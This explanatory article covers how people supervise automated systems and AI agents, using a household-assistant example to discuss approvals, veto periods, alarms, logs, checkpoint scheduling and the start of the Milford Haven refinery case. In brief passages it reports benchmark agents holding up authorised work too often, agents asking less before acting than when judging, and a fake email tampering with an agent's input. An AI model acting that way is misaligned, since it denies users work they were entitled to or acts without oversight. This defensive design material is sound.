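# Override and oversight interfaces for automated actions: alerts, approvals, stop controls, logs and dashboards

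## What a person needs in order to supervise an automated system

Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a machine carries out a task while a person is responsible for watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Power stations and airliners have worked this way for decades, and software that buys things and writes letters on someone's behalf now does too. *Supervisory Control Systems*, a 1983 chapter from the US National Research Council, described fifteen years of growth in jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

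An automated action is something a system does in the world or to data without a person performing that step, such as lighting a furnace at six in the morning or deleting old files. The supervisor is the person who is responsible for watching the system and can intervene, whether a control-room operator, a driver, a software developer or someone at home. An agent is software built on a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a web browser or a mail account. Because of agents, people who never had to think about supervision now have to do it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake in a chat often remains text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or leak a secret.

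### A household assistant

A hypothetical household agent controls the thermostat, the front door lock and the valve on the water main, and it can send email and place orders from the resident's accounts. Its mistakes differ widely in how much harm they do and how easily the resident can undo them. If the agent turns the heating down too far, she can turn it back up after an hour of discomfort. If it unlocks the door at noon, she can relock it later, but someone may already have come in. If it leaves the water on when a pipe is cracked, the leak can ruin a floor in an afternoon. She may be able to cancel a mistaken order until the seller ships it, but she can't take back an email after the agent sends it.

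The word "user" can refer to people in several different roles. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the party that grants a system its authority from the operator who approves, monitors or takes over, and both from the people the system affects. The resident who set up the assistant granted its authority, but her teenage son may be the only one at home when somebody has to stop it. The dog-walker in front of a locked door is affected by the assistant but has neither of those roles, and an alert on the resident's phone doesn't help him. Zhu and Cai argue that affected people need separate channels for notice, objection and remedy.

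### What each channel can and cannot do

An oversight channel is any interface that lets the supervisor learn about automated actions or change them. Suppose the assistant misreads a conversation about moving house and writes to the landlord to end the lease.

If the resident's phone shows "Email sent to landlord" a minute after the email goes out, she has received a notification, a message that tells her an action has happened or will happen but doesn't delay it. She can write again to explain, but the landlord already has the first email. If the notification had come ten minutes before the email went out, with a cancel button, she could have stopped it, but only if she looked at her phone in time. An approval request holds the action until a person allows or refuses it, so the email would not go out just because she missed the message. Approval requests cause delay, since nothing goes out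 while she sleeps. They also cause approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them.

An alarm is a notification that calls for a timely response, such as a siren that sounds when a sensor under the sink gets wet. It directs attention to the leak but does not stop it. Nuisance alarms, which are false or need no response, are a further problem. To intervene, the supervisor uses an override to stop, replace or reverse an automated action, perhaps with an undo command or a manual valve. A stop button can work perfectly without showing when to press it, which is why Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

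The action log and the audit dashboard are useful mainly after the system has acted. The log records what the system did, when, on whose authority and with what effect. The dashboard is a screen that summarises logged actions to help a person review them and find errors. Both come too late to stop the email to the landlord, but they can help a person spot patterns. For example, a resident who reads back through the March log may find that the assistant ordered the same water filter four times, and can change what it may buy in April.

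### Notice, understand, decide, act in time

A person can change an outcome through any of these channels only if they notice that something needs attention, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act in time. In the water valve example, the assistant opens the main on Friday because the family's return is on the calendar for that day, but the family has stayed away for another week and frost has cracked a pipe in the kitchen.

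The resident may never notice her phone buzzing in a coat pocket. If she does look, the message reads "Main valve: open", which is accurate but sounds reassuring. To understand it, she would have to connect it with an empty house and a flow meter that shows water running. She would then have to choose between closing the valve from her phone and ringing a neighbour, and she may hesitate because she does not know whether shutting off the water will damage the boiler. When she presses "close", the app asks for a password that she last typed a year ago.

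Because each step depends on the one before it, the chances multiply:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(understand, having noticed) × P(decide well, having understood) × P(act in time, having decided)

Suppose a supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and she gets through each step nine times in ten. She will succeed at all four about 66% of the time. If she notices only one event in five, no improvement to the wording or the buttons can raise her success rate above 20%. She must also finish all four steps in the time between the first signal and the moment when the damage becomes permanent. A louder alert that saves thirty seconds at the start achieves little if a login screen adds two minutes at the end.

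Understanding is probably the step where agents differ most from older machines. Chen and colleagues point out that windows change while an agent is at work, and that the state of a tool may become visible only after a call to it has succeeded. The agent may therefore be acting on incomplete or outdated information, and a supervisor who relies on the agent's own account will have the same gaps. A mouse click by itself reveals little about what it does, even when it confirms something destructive. A typed command is often easier to inspect afterwards, but it usually has more direct power over files and networks, so one mistake can do more damage.

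### Levels of automation

How much of this the person has to do depends on how much the machine does alone. The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table paraphrases the wording that later became common and pairs each level with the oversight channel that fits it.

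| Level | What the computer does | What the supervisor has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A choice among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A choice among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | An approval request |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A notification before the act, with a stop control |
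| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A notification after the act |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | An action log or dashboard |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Whatever notifications the system selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that a person who does nothing permits the action instead of preventing it. The person's control then depends on the length of the veto period. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) reprinted the scale with a restricted time to veto instead. If the assistant announces at three in the morning that it will unlock the door in ten minutes, the house is at level 7 in practice, because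 the resident will not read the message until breakfast.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the single scale by function. A system can gather information, analyse it, select a decision and carry out an action, and designers can automate each function to a different degree. The four functions roughly match the person's four steps. In the house, the assistant might read the flow meter continuously and infer a leak on its own (high automation of information and analysis), then propose to close the valve and wait for an answer (much lower automation of decision and action). For the thermostat, it might do all four alone. Calling the whole assistant "level 5" or "level 7" would be misleading, and it makes more sense to ask which level is right for each action.

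Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. One complaint is that the scale covers only cases where more automation means less human control, whereas a good automatic leak detector arguably gives a resident more control over her water than she had before. Zhu and Cai object to any single scale of autonomy for agents. They describe a system on three dimensions: the authority delegated to it, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. A less capable assistant with permission to spend money for a year could need closer supervision than a more capable one that only drafts shopping lists.

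### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots and other operators, gave the field its usual term for what a supervisor must have in mind, "situation awareness". It means perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The resident who reads "Main valve: open" has perceived a fact. She comprehends the situation when she connects the open valve to the cracked pipe, and she projects what will happen when she realises that the water will reach the floorboards before the neighbour gets home from work.

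People who only watch an automated system tend to lose situation awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored rules, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Their results suggest that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. People who work out an answer hold the situation in mind differently from people who look over a machine's answer. The size of the loss depended heavily on how much control the operator kept. These findings are directly relevant to approval requests, where a person typically looks over an answer they didn't produce.

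People can perform better with less involvement, though. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested thirty people on a demanding control task and varied the division of work between person and computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing among them and carrying out the choice. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the choice, but this arrangement made recovery worse after a failure. Automation that helps most in normal operation can therefore do harm when it fails, and an average over both conditions will tend to hide this. A laboratory study of thirty people cannot establish how large the effect is in a kitchen or a car. Its participants also experienced failures within a session, whereas a resident may not experience her first for two years.

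### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge had set out the reasons more than a decade earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from flight decks. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. These are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation damages the operator's ability to do either.

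Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

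A third loss is knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior. Someone who must take over immediately has no time to do this and acts on minimal information. The resident who gets a phone alert during a meeting is in the same position.

Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, Bainbridge states that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, and someone must notice when they fail. The traditional practice of making operators write down readings does not reliably keep them attentive, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the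 person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If a person needs to follow the details, Bainbridge says, the computer must make decisions by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

Good automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it, which holds the readings steady until the controller can correct no further. When a boiler is failing, a thermostat can keep the room at 20 degrees by running the burner longer each week, until one cold night the temperature drops. Bainbridge advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and that they should monitor for unusual corrections as well as unusual readings. The assistant could report the burner's increasing hours long before the room gets cold.

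Her five-page paper presents an argument and no experiment of her own. Its flat claim about half an hour is too strong to apply unchanged to every kind of screen and task. The decay of manual skill also matters less at home, because closing a valve takes little of the fine timing that a chemical process demands. But the problem of checking a faster decision-maker seems to apply more strongly to an agent that compares two hundred listings before it places an order.

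Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and how much a shutdown costs. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop by itself. A water valve that closes when it detects a leak fits this case well. When a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. People can respond to slower failures, provided that they practise, either by controlling the system by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. Adding a human check to everything does not solve the problem. She cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's work.

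"Ironies of Automation" concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Plants and airlines can pay for simulators. A household won't, but a resident can find the valve's brass handle before she needs it and close the valve by hand twice a year, which also shows whether it still turns.

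## Deciding which actions to ask about, announce or only record

A household assistant may act hundreds of times a week, and asking the resident about every action would give her more work than she had without it. She or the company that designs the assistant has to decide in advance which actions need her answer first, which the assistant takes and tells her about, and which it only logs. A standing rule is one such decision, which allows a class of actions, forbids it, or requires the assistant to ask first.

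### Listing and rating the actions

The list should name effects. An entry like "uses the browser" is useless because it covers both reading a weather forecast and cancelling the home insurance. Chen and colleagues point out that two ways of operating software can look equally capable but differ in how far a mistake spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

One instruction may need several entries. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios for agents, includes a request to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do that. Deleting it permanently is harder to justify from the same request. The object can matter as much as the method. In an example from *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, an agent that switches off devices must leave the refrigerator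 and the security camera on.

Each entry then gets five ratings. The first is the harm to everyone affected if the action is wrong. The second is reversibility, which *AURA-Eval* treats as how far someone can restore the affected thing afterwards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for automating software security, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". An undo option that expires before anyone notices the mistake should not count towards this rating.

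The third rating is the chance of error. This includes the chance that the assistant competently does something the resident never wanted, or that an outsider has tampered with what it reads, for example by sending a fake email from a plumber who needs to be let in. An independent check, such as a flow meter that confirms the valve has closed, lowers the rating. The fourth is the time available, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses as the time left to make the decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. An approval request cannot work if this ratio is below one. The last is how disruptive an interruption would be. It takes a few seconds of attention in the afternoon but is much more disruptive at night.

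### Five classes

The ratings place each action in one of five classes:

- **Forbid.** The assistant never does it, even on request. This suits actions that would disable a safeguard or widen the assistant's own permissions, which a person should carry out by hand.
- **Ask first.** The harm is serious or permanent, and there is time for a proper look.
- **Act after a veto period.** The assistant announces the action and goes ahead if nobody objects.
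- **Act and notify.** The action is easy to reverse, or too urgent to wait.
- **Record only.** The harm is small and the action is frequent.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler version with three tiers. The system only logs web searches and file reads, sends a non-blocking notification when it drafts an email, and waits for approval before taking high-risk, irreversible or expensive actions.

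In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), software checks prohibitions first, then permissions, and asks a person about any action that neither covers. This order prevents a broad permission to send email from overriding a specific ban on writing to the bank. If the classes of action are too coarse, the system blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they become tedious to keep up to date.

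Products already mix these approaches. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Codex asks when a task needs to go beyond its sandbox (a closed-off working area), Cursor asks when its risk estimate passes a threshold, and Claude Code lets users write their own rules.

Pochampally's results suggest that an agent looks much safer when it applies written rules about which actions to ask about, announce or only record than when it decides for itself. He gave ten models the same 48 scenarios twice, first as proposed actions to judge and then as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting, and the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When a written policy determined the right decision, the three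 models he tested made it in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Those cases were short and artificial, and a real household's rules will be messier.

People also disagree about when an agent should act without asking. Three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios, and their agreement on this question was only moderate (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). When the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, about half of the students' votes still favoured going ahead, while the models became far less willing to do so. A manufacturer's default classes will therefore be wrong for many homes.

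Systems can also ask too often, since not every action that commits the user to something warrants a question. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark by Oguz Serdar and Cuneyt Mertayak, tells models to ask only when a step is materially risky, for instance because it is destructive, costly or based on conflicting evidence. Pochampally notes that the models in that benchmark still held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

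### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

The ratings can be made into a calculation. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out the classic version for LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to make calendar appointments. LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted this help. It then chose whether to make the appointment, ask about it or do nothing.

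There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Each gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(do nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

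The system should act when the first is larger. Setting the two equal gives a threshold probability p*:

p* = a / (a + b)

Here a is how much worse an unwanted action scores than doing nothing, and b is how much better a wanted action scores than doing nothing. Suppose the household assistant is deciding whether to order a water filter. Ordering it scores 1 if the resident wants it and 0 if she doesn't, and doing nothing scores 0.5 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't. Then a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the assistant should order the filter only if it is at least 67% sure she wants it.

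Asking is a third option with two utilities of its own. A question usually does less damage than an unwanted action but is more annoying than getting what one wanted without being asked. If asking scores 0.9 when she wants the filter and 0.8 when she doesn't, there are two thresholds instead of one. The assistant should do nothing if the probability that she wants the filter is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 89%, and order the filter if it is above 89%.

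The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz gives the example of a user who is deeply absorbed in another task, for whom an unwanted action is worse, so the threshold for acting is higher. Asking such a user a question is also worse. If the resident is in a meeting and both scores for asking drop by 0.2, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should either order or do nothing.

LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly, without assigning utilities. This is probably more practical, because few people can say whether a missed filter order is worth 0.5 or 0.6. Horvitz collected timing data from several users but did not test whether his thresholds served people better than a cruder rule.

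### When a question is worth its cost

Horvitz was mainly concerned with guessing what the user wants. Oversight also depends on whether the person will spot a mistake when asked. To include this in a simplified test, let p now be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, d the chance that the person catches a wrong action when asked, and c the loss caused by asking.

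Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With a question, the person pays c every time and still suffers the errors she misses, so the expected cost is c + p × L × (1 − d). Asking is better when:

p × L × d > c

Suppose an order is wrong 2% of the time, each wrong order loses 50 euros, and each question takes 20 cents' worth of the resident's attention. If she catches half of the wrong orders, each question saves an average of 0.02 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.50 euros, so asking is worthwhile. If she catches only 13.6%, a low rate but one found in research on approval requests, each question saves 0.136 euros, less than the 0.20 euros it costs. Asking breaks even at a catch rate of 20%. The order is equally risky in both cases, so knowing an action's risk isn't enough to decide whether to ask about it.

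The test leaves out several things, the largest of which may be wrongful refusals, where the person stops a correct action. If the resident refuses 4% of correct orders and each refusal costs her 10 euros in inconvenience, asking costs another 0.98 × 0.04 × 10 = 0.39 euros. Asking is then no longer worthwhile, even with a catch rate of one half.

The test also treats c as fixed, but in practice approval fatigue raises it with each extra question. Average losses are a poor guide to disasters, since a family that can absorb a hundred 50-euro mistakes may not be able to absorb a single 5,000-euro one. The loss may also fall on a neighbour who had no say in the trade-off.

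### Veto periods

The test compares asking with acting at once. The veto period, in which silence counts as permission, lies between the two. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions as they run, recommends treating an unanswered approval request as a refusal. For actions put on hold until more information arrives, it requires refusal by default after a time limit. Similarly, an unanswered question in LookOut disappeared after a while and nothing happened.

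A veto period therefore makes sense when wrongly skipping an action would be about as bad as wrongly performing it, and the person is likely to see the announcement in time. Suppose the assistant announces the filter order six hours ahead, the resident reads the message in time in 80% of cases, and she then catches half of the errors. Each announcement saves an average of 0.02 × 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 euros. If a message that needs no reply takes attention worth 5 cents, the net gain is 0.35 euros, slightly more than the 0.30 from an approval request. If the window is ten minutes and she reads the message in time in only 10% of cases, the saving drops to 5 cents and the net gain to zero.

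The delay should therefore depend on how often people look at their phones. It also has to end while the action can still help, which rules out a long veto period for a leak. For decisions that must be made faster than a person can review them, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests either not automating the action or letting the system act within preset limits while someone can halt it. One of its examples is a block on a suspicious network address that expires automatically. The household equivalent is a heating boost that turns itself off after an hour.

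### Sorting the household's actions

The table applies the five ratings to the assistant. The ratings are illustrative, and a different family might reasonably change several of them.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can she undo it? | Chance of error | Time available | Cost of interrupting | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the heating by up to 2 degrees | Slight discomfort | Yes | Moderate | Hours | High for the stakes | Record only |
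| Close the water main when the leak sensor gets wet | No water for a while | Yes | Moderate | Minutes | Low | Act and notify |
| Unlock the door at noon for a dog-walker on the calendar | Theft | Only the lock | Very low | Minutes | Moderate | Act and notify |
| Reorder a water filter | 50 euros | Until it ships | Low | Days | Low | Act after a six-hour veto period |
| Open the water main when the family may be away | Ruined floor | No | Moderate | Hours | Low | Ask first |
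| Email the landlord about the lease | Loss of the home | No | Low | Days | Low | Ask first |
| Unlock the door at 3 a.m. with no visitor expected | Intruder while people sleep | Only the lock | High | Minutes | High | Ask first |
| Switch off the leak alarm | Unnoticed flooding | Only before a leak | Low | Days | Low | Forbid |

The door appears twice because the same command belongs to different classes at different times. At noon, with a dog-walker on the calendar, unlocking the door might be wrong once in a thousand times, with a loss of 500 euros. Even if the resident catches 80% of errors, asking her saves only 0.40 euros on average, and interrupting a meeting could easily cost her more. At 3 a.m., with nobody expected, the chance of an error may be one in five and the loss 2,000 euros. At the same 80% catch rate, asking saves 320 euros on average, and it would still be worth waking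 her if she were too sleepy to catch most errors.

A veto period is no use if the homeowner is asleep and can't object to the assistant unlocking the door. But treating her silence as a refusal could lock out her son if he has no key, so he needs another way in. If the smoke alarm is sounding, the door should unlock at once. Rules should depend on conditions the assistant can check, such as the time, the calendar and the smoke alarm. A rule such as "ask if the situation seems unusual" leaves the assistant to decide when to ask.

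### Where to place checks in a long task

Many tasks have a dozen or more steps, none of which would justify asking the user on its own. An assistant buying a week's groceries might search for items, compare prices and fill a cart. If it misreads the list at step two, the later steps may be wasted. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem.

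In an initial study, eight people supervised commercial agents on five tasks. They typically checked the result at the end. If it was wrong, they went back through the history to find the first bad step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

The model gives each of these activities a time and looks for the checkpoints that minimise the expected total. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each step succeeds with probability r and the times are the same for every step, the expected remaining time is:

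T[i, j] = t_confirm + r^(j−i) × T*[j] + Σ r^(m−i−1) × (1 − r) × ( (m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + T*[m − 1] )

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j at which the first error could occur, and T*[x] is the shortest expected time from step x onwards if the person places all later checks in the best positions. The first term is the time the check takes. The second covers the case where there is no error and the task continues. The third covers an error at step m, after which the person inspects the steps up to m, explains the correction and waits for the agent to redo the work from m to j. An algorithm starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each position. The full version allows reliability and times to differ between steps.

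As one would expect, the resulting schedules include more checks when steps are less reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, they check nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, but only once, at the end, when each succeeds 99% of the time. They also add checks where unreliable steps cluster.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task (online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked), once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and errors, so the main difference was the timing of the checks. Average completion time fell from 264.7 seconds with the single check to 228.9 seconds with the checkpoints, or by 13.54%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and about 2%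 when it came in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer with the checkpoints. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred the single check and two had no preference.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of the extra checks. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, but the reliabilities the researchers assumed imply that about a third of runs would finish without one, and in those runs a check only adds time. The experiment also included only one alternative for comparison. In a separate simulation, the model's schedule did only slightly better than random checks at the best frequency, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a sensible number of checks.

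A bigger limitation for oversight is that the model accounts only for time. It assumes that the person recognises an error at a checkpoint, although people failed to identify one in five of the 40 trials in the first study. It also assumes that the agent can redo any step, which is false for a sent email. As agents become more reliable, the schedule will include fewer checks, but an irreversible step still needs one however fast the task runs. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checkpoints for such steps to future work. The resident would first mark the steps that belong to "ask first" and then use a schedule like theirs for the rest.

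### Unknown error rates and small harms that add up

These calculations depend on error rates that hardly anyone knows. For the 50-euro order, with a catch rate of one half, asking is worthwhile only if at least 0.8% of orders are wrong. To be about 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the resident would need about 375 orders in a row without a mistake, which would take more than nine years at 40 orders a year.

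The error rate decides only the cases where the possible harm is moderate. If a wrong email to the landlord could cost 10,000 euros, asking the resident first is worth the 20 cents it costs, even if she catches only 13.6% of errors and only one email in 5,000 is wrong. If a wrong heating change can cost at most 50 cents, asking is not worth 20 cents unless the assistant is wrong more than 40% of the time, even if she catches every error. When nobody knows the error rate, the resident can classify most actions by their harm and reversibility, and start the doubtful ones in the stricter class.

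She can relax a rule as evidence comes in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends loosening approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping a tally for each kind of step, starting from published test results and adding each success and failure. This tally counts unnoticed mistakes as successes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes learning from the user's habits, so that an action she always approves eventually needs no approval. That is riskier, because a person who has stopped reading the questions also approves everything. The evidence for relaxing a rule should come from checked results, such as deliveries that match what the family needed.

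Rating actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up. Zhu and Cai warn that a series of individually permitted steps can produce a result that nobody would have permitted. Limits on totals help with the simplest cases. A 50-euro limit per order would have allowed each of the four filters in the March log, but a limit of one filter every three months would have stopped the second.

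## Designing notifications and alarms that people act on

When the household assistant closes the water main because a sensor got wet, it has to tell the resident. Whether she acts on the message depends partly on how many earlier messages from the same sensor were false alarms. The sensor's threshold largely determines how often false alarms occur.

### Setting the threshold

A leak sensor measures moisture and sounds an alarm when the reading passes a threshold. A splash from a mop can raise the reading when there is no leak, and a real leak may begin as a trickle that barely registers. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of distinguishing signal from noise, sorts the outcomes into four kinds. If there is a leak, the alarm can sound (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). If there is no leak, it can sound (a false alarm) or stay silent (a correct rejection).

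A lower threshold catches more leaks and produces more false alarms, and a higher one does the opposite. If the readings on leak days and dry days follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two peaks, d′, measures how well the sensor can tell them apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A sensor that catches 95% of leaks and sounds on 1% of dry days has a d′ of about 1.64 + 2.33 = 3.97. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. If the resident raises the threshold until the sensor sounds on only 0.1% of dry days, it will catch about 81% of leaks. To cut false alarms without missing more leaks, she needs a better sensor or a second source of evidence, such as a flow meter.

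The theory also gives a best threshold. If p is the chance of a leak on any day, the sensor should sound when:

P(reading | leak) / P(reading | no leak) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose leaks happen on one day in 1,000, a missed leak costs 5,000 euros more than a caught one, and a false alarm causes 5 euros' worth of trouble. The right-hand side is then about 1. At that threshold, this sensor would catch 98% of leaks but sound about 24 false alarms for every real one. The formula assumes that the resident responds to the twenty-fifth alarm as she did to the first. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect alerts, cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods that drops this assumption. They showed that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

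### Why most alarms about rare hazards are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare enough. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the share of alarms that are real is:

P(leak | alarm) = p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

If a leak occurs on one day in 1,000, a sensor with a 95% hit rate and a 1% daily false-alarm rate will give the resident an average of 0.95 real alarms and 9.99 false ones in 1,000 days. Only about 8.7% of the alarms are real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping the same hit rate raises this to about 49%. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the sensor could give a false alarm only about once every 26 years.

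*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this argument about devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Collisions are so rare that few warnings will precede one, even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that the problem often persists even when the threshold for a warning is very strict. The same problem affects software that checks an agent's outgoing emails. If one email in 1,000 is wrong and the checker performs like the first leak sensor, more than nine in ten of its warnings will be about correct emails.

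Some nuisance alarms are easier to understand than others. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which go off at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which respond to a situation that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. A leak sensor that sounds whenever someone mops the floor is annoying, but the resident can see why it went off and move it, which she couldn't do if the alarms were random.

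### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People usually respond to an unreliable alarm some of the time. In an experiment reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

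The table shows what would happen if the resident behaved like the majority. The last column is the sensor's hit rate multiplied by the share of alarms she answers, which equals the share of alarms that are real.

| Leak sensor | Leaks that trigger an alarm | Dry days with a false alarm | Alarms that are real | Leaks she responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95% | 1% | 8.7% | 8% |
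| Same sensor, stricter threshold | 81% | 0.1% | 45% | 36% |
| Better sensor | 95% | 0.1% | 49% | 46% |

With the stricter threshold, the sensor misses more leaks, but the resident responds to over four times as many. The exact figures probably don't carry over to a kitchen, where the stakes are higher than in a laboratory and she may get only four alarms a year. Matching is also a poor policy for her. At 8.7% reliability and 5,000 euros per leak, checking saves about 434 euros per alarm on average, so she should check every time unless a check costs more than that. She may be hard to persuade of this after ten false alarms.

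An alarm system affects what people do both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called these two responses compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are real, and reliance only on how often silence means safety. The original leak sensor deserves much less trust when it sounds than when it is silent, because more than nine in ten of its alarms are false, while the chance of a leak during silence is only about one in 20,000.

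In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared four groups of people flying a simulated drone. They had to complete a mission and search the ground while watching gauges for system faults. One group had no automated help with the gauges, another had a perfectly reliable monitor, and the other two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, because people who can't trust a silent monitor have to keep checking the gauges themselves. The results were consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance.

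Other experiments suggest that compliance and reliance are not fully separate. In some of them, false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. This is a reason to weigh a false alarm more heavily than a miss. Misses still cause problems, though. In a laboratory monitoring task with miss-prone alarms that were between 68.75% and 93.75% reliable, every group did better than people without an alarm, but at the lowest reliability people had to put more attention into monitoring and did relatively worse on another task.

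### The Milford Haven explosion

A plant operator may have to monitor hundreds of sensors at once, and a single fault can set off many of them. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated such a case after an explosion at an oil refinery in Wales and summarised it in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the plant, and lightning started a fire that shut down the unit that supplied them. By the end of the morning, the only affected unit still running was the one that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into one of its vessels, but a faulty valve had closed the vessel's outlet. The control system showed the valve as open.

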